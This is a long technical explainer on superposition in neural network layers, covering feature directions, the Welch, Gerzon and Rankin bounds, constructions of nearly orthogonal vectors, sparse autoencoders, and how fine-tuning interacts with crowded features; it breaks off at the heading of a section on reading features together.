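# How Many Features a Neural Network Layer Can Store, and What Fine-Tuning Does to Them

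## What does it mean for a layer to store more features than it has dimensions?

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". A dimension is one of the numbers the layer computes. Superposition makes a network hard to interpret because the numbers in its internal state need not each stand for one thing. It may also make a network hard to retrain safely, because features that share dimensions can interfere with one another.

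A language model is a stack of layers that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, every layer produces a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, which is the next layer's input. In current models, d is usually in the thousands. Geometrically, the activation vector is an arrow in a space of d dimensions. Researchers loosely call its coordinates neurons.

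### Features as directions

The usual account of what such an arrow means is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that every feature has a direction of its own, and that the activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here h is the activation vector, n is the number of features, and fᵢ is the value of feature i on the present input, which is zero when the feature is absent. The feature vector wᵢ gives the direction and length with which the layer represents feature i in its activation. On any one input, only a small number k of the n values are nonzero. For example, a recipe for onion soup activates food features and leaves those for chess openings and tax law at zero. Features that are rarely active are called sparse.

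The idea that features are directions predates today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic roughly works on word vectors, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender had a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) for the current popularity of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and counts 447 new papers using it in 2025, against two in 2022. *Toy Models of Superposition* also gives a reason to expect such directions. Most of a network's computation consists of linear maps (weighted sums), so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

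A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer stores n features and n is larger than d, some of the feature vectors must overlap. The overlap between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues put it forward, is that trained networks store features along almost perpendicular directions, of which a high-dimensional space has a great many. The remaining overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the others that overlap with it look slightly active too, and their readings are off by that amount. Sparsity limits interference because a feature that is rarely active rarely interferes with others.

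### Overlap and neurons with several meanings

Elhage and colleagues were trying to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons can also occur without superposition, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Two features can be stored in two dimensions along the axes, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, they become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron then carries 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so both neurons respond to both features. The two vectors are still perpendicular, though, and rotating back recovers each value exactly. The neurons mix the features only because the feature vectors no longer line up with the axes. Superposition concerns the angles between feature vectors,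 which rotation doesn't change.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature vector must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single readout must recover the value of every feature with R² ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance, so a perfect readout scores 1 and a readout that always outputs the feature's average scores 0.

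The second condition matters most, because a thousand directions can be drawn in a plane, but the plane stores a thousand features only if their values can be recovered. Two overlapping features in a layer of a thousand dimensions also satisfy the definition, even if the layer has fewer features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the recoverable features per dimension, a ratio that exceeds 1 only when the layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

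### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of crowding is a one-dimensional layer that stores two features, whose vectors are +1 and −1. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability p and inactive (0) otherwise. The activation is then h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the values of the two features.

We can read the features back with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. (Many networks apply a ReLU or a similar but smoother function between their linear steps.) ReLU(h) is the reading of the first feature, and ReLU(−h) is the reading of the second.

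| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Readings | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | (1−p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | p(1−p) | 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | p(1−p) | −1 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | no, both wrong |

The readout fails only when both features are active. The +1 and the −1 then cancel, and since h is also 0 when neither feature is active, no readout of any kind can tell the two cases apart. Each feature's mean squared error is p². Its variance is p(1−p), so

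R² = 1 − p²/(p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p).

This gives 0.89 for features active 10% of the time and 0.99 for features active 1% of the time. As features become rarer, one dimension comes closer to holding two of them without loss.

A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another, does far worse. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1−p) and the variance of h is twice that, so the best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. Its R² is exactly 1/2 for any p, because half of the variance in h comes from the other feature, and making both features rarer shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor. The ReLU does better because the sign of h shows which feature is active, and a ReLU can set values of one sign to zero.

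Instead of sharing the dimension, the layer could use it for the first feature and drop the second. If the readout then outputs 0 for the missing feature, the total error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing with the ReLU readout, so sharing has the lower error when p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues point out that outputting the missing feature's average is better than outputting 0. This reduces the error of dropping a feature to p(1−p), and sharing with the ReLU readout then has the lower error only when p is below 1/3. With the best linear readout, sharing leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, for a total error of p(1−p), which is the same as dropping a feature at every p.

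Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on a version of this problem where an active feature could take any value between 0 and 1. They varied how often the features were active and how heavily the training loss weighted the second feature. Each trained network left the second feature out, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features as opposites. The solution changed abruptly as these settings varied, much as a direct calculation of the losses predicts. The same reasoning applies with more features. When activity is rare enough, nearly every input that activates any feature activates only one, and on such inputs a ReLU removes negative interference, so that interference adds nothing to the loss. A network with a linear output can't remove this interference, so it stores only the d most important features.

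The assumption that the features are independent matters as much as the ReLU. If two features never occur together, the last row of the table no longer applies and the readout is perfect at any p. If they usually occur together, storing them as opposites is a poor choice, and a positive overlap can even help. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia, and found that "December" contributed to the readout of "Christmas". This interference is informative because the two words often occur together in the data. Natural text is full of such correlations, so the independent case helps explain the mechanism but is a poor guide to exactly how a language model arranges its features.

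### Writing a feature and reading it

In the example the readout used the same two numbers, +1 and −1, as the feature vectors did. Nothing requires this. The readout vector rᵢ is the direction along which a later layer, or a researcher's probe, reads feature i, and a linear reading works out as

rᵢ·h = (rᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + the sum over all other features j of (rᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ.

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. The dot product of a feature's readout vector with each of the other features' vectors therefore has to be small. The overlap between the feature vectors themselves matters less directly.

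*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the point with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. As a numerical example, let w_cat = (1, 0) and w_happy = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap with a dot product of 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) can be used to read "cat", and (0, 1.25) to read "happy". Each readout vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature vector and 0 with the other, so both readings are exact despite the large overlap.

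This trick needs at least as many dimensions as features. When n is greater than d, the n-by-n table of products rᵢ·wⱼ has rank at most d, so it cannot have ones along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Some pair of features must interfere, and in general a linear readout can at best spread the interference across many pairs so that each interferes only a little.

Garg and colleagues use the distinction to split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, and the second is that each feature's value can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The +1 and −1 example satisfies the first claim and fails the second. They also prove that readings can stay accurate even when each feature's readout vector is nearly perpendicular to its feature vector. Their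 construction adds one long common component to every feature vector and a different, nearly perpendicular one to every readout vector, so that all the feature vectors point nearly the same way, as do all the readout vectors. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout vector must nearly coincide with its feature vector, and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular. Whether a real model can have such unusual geometry therefore depends partly on the lengths of its vectors.

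### When one direction is not enough

The idea that each feature has its own direction is an assumption. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of it, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. There are counterexamples to the strong form, but the weak form is nearly impossible to refute.

The number of features in a layer, n, depends on what counts as a feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99 percent. The model did represent the board along straight directions, but the researchers had first probed for the color of each piece instead of whose it was. Elhage and colleagues offered no final definition of a feature, but worked with the idea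 that it is anything a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron to. Without a more precise definition, one can't look up n for a given model, and any claim about how full a layer is will also be vague.

Days of the week are the best-known exception to the idea that each feature is a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in calendar order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circle, since intervening on it changed their answers to sums with weekdays. The general picture still holds if some features occupy a small subspace instead of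 a line, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular to one another.

Later work has made the exception look less clear-cut. Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months in their word-compressing network, which by construction gives each month its own feature and a single vector. Months that are close in the calendar appear in the same passages, and these correlations produce the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the positions between weekdays on the circle carry any meaning in a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the activation halfway from one day towards the next changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A move of equal size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Activations did not fall between two days when the model was uncertain between them, either.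 The weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring. But weekdays are discrete anyway, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous properties such as colour. For counting purposes, one direction per feature is a fair first approximation, though correlated features can share a plane because of their correlation rather than a lack of space.

### Estimating features and changing them

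The feature vectors were given in the examples above, but in a trained model they are unknown, and the most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation h, it computes a list of values z = ReLU(Eh + b), most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c, where the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c are learned. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the activity in z. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Its column in D estimates a feature vector, and its row in E estimates a readout vector.

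*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early use of the method to take features out of superposition in small language models. SAEs have since grown larger. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on single layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B, with targets of 80 or 160 active latents at a time. The experimenter chooses the dictionary size, so the number of latents doesn't measure how many features the model has.

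*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which researchers use to compare two models. In this use, a crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once. The models share one list of latent values, but each latent has a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction has almost no length for one model, the latent probably belongs only to the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) places every latent on a scale from 0 (present only in the original model) to 1 (present only in the retrained one) and treats those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

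The models that such studies compare usually differ by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freeze the original weight matrices and train only two thin matrices for each chosen one, adding their product to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter's contribution to that matrix's output stays within the same eight dimensions for every input. In a crowded layer, those dimensions will overlap with the vectors of many features, including some unrelated to the new task.

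Alignment fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Developers either train the model on conversations in which an assistant answers well and declines dangerous requests, or let the model produce answers and reinforce those that people or another model rate highly. Both methods start from a model whose layers are already full of features, and have to add, strengthen or redirect features within the layers' existing dimensions.

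If this picture is right, we should be able to calculate how many feature vectors fit into d dimensions at a given overlap, and how many of those features the next layer can read and compute with when k are active at once. We can then ask whether trained networks come close to these limits or leave most of the room unused. Fine-tuning also tests the picture, because when training lengthens or turns one feature vector, the readings of every feature that overlaps with it should shift by an amount we can calculate from the geometry. Experiments must determine whether this shift can be measured in a real model and whether it explains, as suspected, why fine-tuned models forget old skills and why a little further training can weaken their refusals.

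## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a given number of dimensions?

The number of directions that fit depends almost entirely on how much overlap we allow. A layer of 2,304 dimensions has room for 2,304 perpendicular directions. It has room for at most 2,993 if we allow overlaps of up to 0.01, and more than a million if we allow 0.03. The theorems behind these figures come mostly from research on radio signal design and sphere packing.

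In this section, ε is the largest absolute overlap we allow between any two feature vectors. All feature vectors have length 1 until the discussion of allocated capacity. The coherence of a set of vectors is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them, so we want to know how large n can be when the coherence is at most ε.

### The smallest possible total overlap

The overlaps form an n-by-n table G, called the Gram matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢ·wⱼ. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to n. Because the vectors lie in d dimensions, G has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The eigenvalues are never negative, and they also sum to n.

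The sum of the squares of all entries of G equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. When d numbers have a fixed sum n, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal to n/d, and it is then n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves the total-overlap bound:

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ n²/d − n = n(n−d)/d.

Each pair counts twice in this sum. For example, five vectors in a plane must have a total of at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and Shi and colleagues point out that a regular pentagon has exactly this total. A set of vectors reaches the minimum when all d eigenvalues are equal. Such a set is called a tight frame. It covers all directions equally, meaning that the squared overlaps of any vector u of length 1 with the n vectors sum to n/d.

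Some pairs of vectors can overlap heavily even when the total squared overlap is minimal. For example, if a set contains each of d perpendicular unit vectors twice, its 2d vectors form a tight frame, but each vector is identical to another, and no readout could tell those two features apart.

The total squared overlap is also nearly the same for careful and careless arrangements. Two random vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so n random vectors have an expected total of n(n−1)/d. For 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, that total is only 3.6% above the minimum. When n is much larger than d, almost any well-spread set has nearly the smallest possible total, and good and bad arrangements differ mainly in their worst pairs.

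### From the total to the worst pair

The largest squared overlap is at least as large as the average one. Dividing the total-overlap bound by the n(n−1) ordered pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974:

coherence ≥ √((n−d)/(d(n−1))).

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the bound is about 1/√d when n is much larger than d. For 2,304 dimensions, this is 1/48, or about 0.0208, and the bound never exceeds it however many vectors we add.

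Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, use the bound to count how many stored items an attention layer with a fixed-size memory can keep apart. Solved for n, it becomes

n ≤ d(1−ε²)/(1−dε²), for ε below 1/√d.

This formula gives the figure of 2,993 for a tolerance of 0.01. As ε rises toward 1/√d, the denominator approaches zero and the limit on n increases indefinitely. Beyond that point, the Welch bound does not limit n.

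Unit vectors reach the Welch bound only if they form an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same absolute value. The simplest example with more vectors than dimensions is three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that every overlap is −1/2. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses these three vectors to represent red, green and blue. In three dimensions, the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron give six vectors with overlaps of ±0.447, which also meet the Welch bound exactly.

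Such sets exist only for special combinations of n and d, and never when n is larger than d(d+1)/2, a limit named after Michael Gerzon. The proof replaces each vector wᵢ with the d-by-d matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ, which is symmetric and so belongs to a space of d(d+1)/2 dimensions. The inner product of two of these matrices is (wᵢ·wⱼ)², which is 1 when i = j and the same constant below 1 whenever i ≠ j. The n-by-n table of these inner products is therefore invertible, which makes the n matrices linearly independent, so n can't exceed the dimension of the space.

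The true minimum coherence is strictly above the Welch value when n exceeds Gerzon's limit, and often when n is below it too. When n is only slightly larger than d, the best arrangement depends on how many equiangular lines fit in a space of dimension n − d. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* uses this connection to find the exact minimum coherence when n − d is 1, 2, 3, 7 or 23.

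### When no overlap may be positive

The Welch bound treats positive and negative overlaps alike, but a ReLU readout can remove negative interference. If a layer arranges its features so that no two overlap positively, Robert Rankin's bounds from 1955 show that it can fit at most 2d of them in d dimensions.

We can see why by picking one vector w from the set and projecting all the others onto the space perpendicular to it. For two of them, u and v, the dot product after projection is u·v − (u·w)(v·w). The first term is zero or negative. Both factors in the second term are also zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and subtracting it leaves a result that is still not positive. Only −w can project to zero, so removing one dimension removes at most two vectors, w and −w. In one dimension, the set can contain only +1 and −1.

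The arrangement that reaches 2d has d perpendicular axes with an opposite pair of features on each, which is the one-dimensional example from the previous section repeated d times. A layer that stores more than 2d features must have some positive overlaps, and a ReLU alone doesn't remove the interference they cause.

The limit is tighter if every overlap has to be clearly negative, at −a or below. The squared length of the sum of all n vectors is n plus all the overlaps, with each pair counted twice, which is at most n − n(n−1)a. A squared length can't be negative, so n is at most 1 + 1/a, and never more than d + 1. This limit applies to one of the feature maps that Ghriss and Chakraborty consider for attention. The map turns two keys y and y′ of length 1 into vectors with overlap (1 + y·y′)/2. An overlap clearly below 1/2 requires y·y′ to be clearly negative, so Rankin's bound allows at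 most d keys, far fewer than the exponential number that the next construction reaches.

### Exponentially many directions at a fixed tolerance

Once ε exceeds 1/√d, random vectors give a simple guarantee of how many directions fit. Garg and colleagues use a standard construction. Choose every coordinate of every vector to be +1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin flip, which makes each vector's length exactly 1. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of d random signs. It is typically about 1/√d, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a much larger value:

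P(|wᵢ·wⱼ| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2).

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one of them exceeds ε is at most the sum of the chances for the single pairs, a step known as the union bound, and this sum is less than n² exp(−dε²/2). That is no more than 1 when

d ≥ (4 ln n)/ε², or equivalently n ≤ exp(dε²/4).

If the chance of failure is below 1, at least one outcome of the coin flips succeeds, so a suitable set of vectors exists. The guaranteed number of directions, n, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, so doubling d squares n. At a tolerance of 0.05, ten times as many features require about 3,700 more dimensions, whether the layer starts with a thousand features or a billion.

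Choosing the vectors one at a time gives a better bound. Each vector rules out the part of the sphere that overlaps with it by more than ε, and we can keep adding vectors until these parts cover the sphere. *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2021) credits the basic form of this covering argument to Chabauty, Shannon and Wyner, who found it independently. Ghriss and Chakraborty's version guarantees at least ½(1−ε²)^(−(d−1)/2) vectors. For small ε this is roughly exp(dε²/2), so the argument guarantees n vectors in about half as many dimensions as the union bound needs.

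Writers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In a common form of the lemma, for any N points in a space of any dimension, there is a linear map into d > (8 ln N)/δ² dimensions that changes the squared distance between any two of them by at most a fraction δ. Applying such a map to the origin and N perpendicular unit vectors produces N nearly perpendicular vectors in d dimensions.

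The growth is again exponential, but the constants are poor. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions*, calculated that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees only 13 vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, at a tolerance of 1/3. The coin-flip argument guarantees about 1.8 billion at the same tolerance. The lemma is weaker here because superposition needs only one suitable set of vectors, whereas the lemma preserves the distances within any set of points. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2026) treats that harder problem as one of lowering a matrix's rank. It uses a random walk through the symmetric matrices that repeatedly halves the rank while keeping the chosen inner products nearly fixed.

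The coin-flip argument also fails at stricter tolerances. In 768 dimensions with a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees only six vectors, even though the coordinate axes alone provide 768. Luisto used computer searches for this range and estimated that the achievable number is between a thousand and a hundred thousand.

### Designed sets and random ones

The estimates differ widely for a layer that must hold 100,000 directions with a coherence of at most 0.05. Ghriss and Chakraborty calculated all of these figures except the one for greedy choice, which follows from their formula.

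| Argument or construction | Dimensions for n = 100,000 and ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
| Welch bound | at least 399 |
| Mutually unbiased bases | 802 |
| Polynomials over a finite field | 2,209 |
| Greedy choice | about 9,750 |
| Random signs with the union bound | about 18,400 |

A set of 100,000 vectors cannot reach the Welch value in 399 dimensions, because Gerzon's limit there is 399 × 400/2 = 79,800 vectors. The smallest number of dimensions that suffices is therefore between 399 and 802.

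Ronald DeVore's polynomial construction is easy to check by hand. It uses 2,209 dimensions, one for each cell of a 47-by-47 grid whose rows and columns are labeled with the integers modulo 47. Each polynomial of degree at most 2, computed modulo 47, passes through one cell in each column. The polynomial's vector has the value 1/√47 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Two different polynomials agree in at most two places, so their vectors overlap by at most 2/47, or about 0.043. There are 47³ = 103,823 such polynomials, each with its own vector.

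Mutually unbiased bases need fewer dimensions. A complex space of s dimensions, where s is a prime or a prime power, has s + 1 bases, each made of perpendicular unit vectors, such that any two vectors from different bases have an inner product of absolute value 1/√s. Writing each complex coordinate as two real ones gives s(s+1) vectors in 2s real dimensions without increasing their overlaps. For s = 401, this gives 161,202 vectors in 802 dimensions, with coherence just under 0.05.

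A second case, with n = 65,536 and d = 2,304, has the proportions of a large SAE dictionary for a small language model. The Welch bound is 0.0205. Random vectors have typical overlaps of almost the same size, 1/48, but with more than two billion pairs, the union bound puts the largest overlap at about 0.14 (about 0.13 using the exact tail of the normal distribution). Mutually unbiased bases with s = 1,151 fit 1.3 million vectors into 2,302 dimensions with a coherence of 0.0295. A designed set can therefore hold twenty times as many directions as this dictionary, with a largest overlap less than a quarter of that for random vectors.

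The same construction with s = 383 places 147,072 vectors in 766 dimensions with a coherence of 0.051. That is more vectors than Luisto's searches suggested for 768 dimensions, at half the tolerance. Random vectors are a useful baseline for a trained network, but their worst pairs are much farther from perpendicular than they have to be. Experiments are needed to tell whether training finds a better arrangement.

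### Upper limits on exponential growth

The Welch bound stays near 1/ε² dimensions however large n becomes, so it can't tell us how many dimensions a billion directions need. A theorem by Noga Alon, which Garg and colleagues use for their own lower bound, fills this gap. Any n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below ε in absolute value has a rank of at least a constant times

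ln n / (ε² ln(1/ε)), for ε between 1/√n and 1/2.

The Gram matrix of vectors in d dimensions has rank at most d, so this is a lower bound on d. It matches the random construction except for a constant and a factor of ln(1/ε).

The idea of the proof is to make the small entries much smaller while controlling the rank. Raise every entry of the Gram matrix to the power m. The diagonal stays at 1, and the other entries shrink to at most ε^m. The new entries are the inner products of vectors whose coordinates are products of m coordinates of the old ones, and such vectors lie in a space of (d+m−1 choose m) dimensions. The eigenvalue argument behind the total-overlap bound then shows that

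(d+m−1 choose m) ≥ n/(1 + (n−1)ε^(2m)).

With m = 1 this inequality is the Welch bound again, and with m = 2 the space on the left is the one used to prove Gerzon's limit. Higher powers can give a stronger lower bound when n is large. For a billion directions at a tolerance of 0.05, m = 1 shows that at least 400 dimensions are needed, and m = 3 raises this to 711. The random construction uses about 33,000. Alon's formula follows from choosing m so that ε^(2m) is about 1/n.

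The theorem would be false without the factor ln(1/ε). Mutually unbiased bases have n close to 1/ε⁴ and d equal to 2/ε², but a lower bound proportional to ln n/ε² would require d to grow at least as fast as ln(1/ε)/ε² as ε shrinks.

Mathematicians have also studied the problem from the other side, by fixing the tolerance and asking how fast n can grow with d. A spherical code is a set of unit vectors in which no two have an inner product above ε. Negative overlaps of any size are allowed, so an upper bound for spherical codes also holds for nearly perpendicular vectors. Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein proved the classic bound in 1978. In the form that *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012) gives, up to a change of variables, it is

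(ln n)/d ≤ (1+a) ln(1+a) − a ln a, where a = ½(1/√(1−ε²) − 1),

apart from a correction that vanishes as d grows. For small ε the right side is about (ε²/4)(1 + ln(4/ε²)), against ε²/2 for the greedy construction. At ε = 0.05 the two rates are 0.0052 and 0.00125, so the true rate of exponential growth is known only to within a factor of about four.

The proof uses a method by Philippe Delsarte. It starts from a sequence of polynomials P₀ = 1, P₁, P₂, …, chosen for the dimension d so that, for any set of unit vectors, the sum of Pⱼ(wᵢ·wₗ) over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is never negative. Suppose F is a combination of these polynomials with no negative coefficients, and F(t) ≤ 0 for every overlap t that the code permits. The sum of F over all pairs is then at least f₀n², where f₀ is the coefficient of P₀. It is also at most nF(1), because only the pairs of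 a vector with itself can contribute positive terms. Hence n ≤ F(1)/f₀. If overlaps must lie between −ε and ε, choosing F(t) = t² − ε² recovers the Welch bound. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein obtained their bound from polynomials of much higher degree.

The older upper bound on n had the best known growth rate for 48 years. *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof by an internal OpenAI model of an exponentially smaller bound for every fixed ε between 0 and 1. The older proof attaches one vector to each point of the code at every polynomial degree it uses. The new proof attaches a subspace instead, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the subspace's dimension, which can grow exponentially with d. At ε = 1/2, the upper bound falls from about 2^(0.4009d) to 2^(0.3966d). The greedy construction reaches about 2^(0.2075d), so most of the gap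 between the construction and the upper bound remains.

These growth rates are a poor guide at the widths of actual layers. For d = 2,304 and ε = 0.05, the 1978 formula without its correction gives about 177,000 vectors, yet mutually unbiased bases provide 1.3 million at a stricter tolerance. The formula falls short because the correction is not small at that width. Simple area arguments overestimate instead. Luisto used area alone to count how many non-overlapping caps fit on a sphere, and for 768 dimensions and a tolerance of zero got about 7 × 10¹¹⁶, although the right answer is 768. For a layer with a few thousand dimensions, the Welch bound and the explicit constructions are much more informative than the growth rates or area arguments.

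### How much of a dimension each feature has

Coherence describes only the worst pair, and it ignores the lengths of the vectors. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work with a number for each feature instead, its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. Cᵢ is 1 if the feature's vector is perpendicular to all the others, and smaller the more they overlap with it. If the layer doesn't store the feature (wᵢ = 0), Cᵢ is defined as 0. Two opposite vectors of equal length have a capacity of 1/2 each, three vectors at 120 degrees have 2/3 each, and the five vectors of a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. In each case, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

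They can never add up to more. Let S be the d-by-d matrix Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, so that the denominator of Cᵢ is wᵢᵀSwᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀSwᵢ)(wᵢᵀS⁺wᵢ),

where S⁺ is the inverse of S on the space that the feature vectors span. Dividing by the denominator gives Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀS⁺wᵢ. Summed over all features, the right side is the trace of S⁺S, which is the rank of S and therefore at most d. The capacities reach this maximum when the features split into mutually perpendicular groups, each of which is a tight frame within its own subspace.

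This result implies the total-overlap bound for vectors of length 1. The squared overlaps, including each vector's overlap with itself, add up to the sum of 1/Cᵢ. Since the n values of Cᵢ are positive and add up to at most d, their reciprocals add up to at least n²/d.

The simplest way to read out a feature is to use its own vector as the readout vector. Scherlis and colleagues point out that if every feature is read this way, and the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then the capacity Cᵢ is the squared correlation between the feature's value and its reading. For the two opposite features from the previous section, this gives 1/2, which equals the R² of their best linear readout.

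Lengthening a feature's vector increases that feature's capacity and reduces the capacity of features whose vectors overlap with it. If one dimension holds two features with vectors +1 and −0.5, their capacities are 0.8 and 0.2. Lengthening the second vector to −1 makes the capacities equal, although neither vector changes direction.

The sum of the capacities has the same weakness as the total overlap. For 65,536 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 2,226, or 97% of the maximum, so a sum near the maximum in a trained network does not show that training arranged the features well. The capacities of individual features are more informative, because they show which features have a dimension nearly to themselves and which share one with many others.

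### Well-separated directions can still collide

These bounds all concern pairs of directions or sums over pairs, but small overlaps can add up when several features are active at once.

The three colour vectors of Ivanitskiy and colleagues are as good as three vectors in a plane can be. They form an equiangular tight frame, they reach the Welch bound and Gerzon's limit, and their capacities sum to 2. Yet a dark red (one third of full red, no green or blue) and a light salmon (full red, two thirds each of green and blue) both produce the activation (1/3, 0), because equal amounts of the three vectors cancel. No readout can distinguish the two colours. If at most two of the three primaries are present at a time, every colour has its own activation. Recovery therefore depends on k, the number of features active at once, which appears in none of the formulas above.

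## How many of the stored features can later layers read and compute with?

How many stored features later layers can use depends on how many are active at once and how the layers read them. The main example in this section is a layer that stores a million features, with at most 20 active on any input. Each reading must be within 0.5 of the feature's value, which is enough to tell a 1 from a 0. If the feature vectors are random and each feature is read with a fixed weighted sum, a simple guarantee that covers every combination of active features requires about 88,000 dimensions. A guarantee that holds with 99% probability for any one combination requires only about 3,060. Computing new features from the stored ones has a separate limit, which depends on the number of parameters.

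### Three vectors whose sum is zero

The three colour vectors from the previous section are at 120 degrees to one another and sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged.

Shi and colleagues work through this case for feature values that are never negative, with ReLU(wᵢ·h) as the reading of feature i. The readings get worse as more features become active:

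| True values | Readings |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two, each feature lowers the other's reading, and the weaker one's reading can fall to zero. A better readout can recover both values if at most two features are active, because the direction of the activation shows which two they are, and its two coordinates then determine their values. No readout can recover the features in the last row, because an input with all three features active at 1 produces the same activation as an input with none active.

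In general, two lists of values f and g produce the same activation if W(f − g) = 0, where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors. If f and g each have at most k nonzero values, their difference has at most 2k. So all lists with at most k nonzero values have different activations if and only if every set of 2k feature vectors is linearly independent. Random vectors meet this condition in as few as 2k dimensions, or 40 in the main example. But with so few dimensions, a tiny error in the activation can cause a large error in the recovered values, and the obvious way to recover them is to try every set of k features.

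### Reading all the features together

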